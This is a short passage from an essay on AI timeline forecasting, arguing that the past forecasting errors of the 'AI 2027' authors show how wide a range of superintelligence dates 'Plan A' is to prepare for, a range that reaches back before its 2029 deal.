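The most practical objection is that the errors run in both directions. In the first grading of AI 2027, which shares its authors with Plan A, events had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026, someone applying that rate to the four years until mid-2030 would have moved Plan A's date for superintelligence to the autumn of 2032. Four months later, the same authors were warning about 2027. Past errors are therefore a better guide to how wide a range of dates to prepare for than to whether to move the date earlier or later. For Plan A, that range has to include years before the 2029 deal.
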